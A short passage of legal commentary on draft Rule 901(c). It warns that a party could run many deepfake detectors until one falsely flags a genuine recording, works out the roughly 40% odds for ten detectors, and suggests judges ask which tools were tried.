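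Draft Rule 901(c) would keep this protection by requiring evidence of fabrication before the other side had to respond. But someone lying about a genuine recording could try detection programs until one flagged it as fake. Suppose ten programs each wrongly flag 5% of genuine recordings, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one flags a genuine call is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The liar could then present that result and leave out the rest. Judges should ask which programs a party tried and how many didn't flag the recording.
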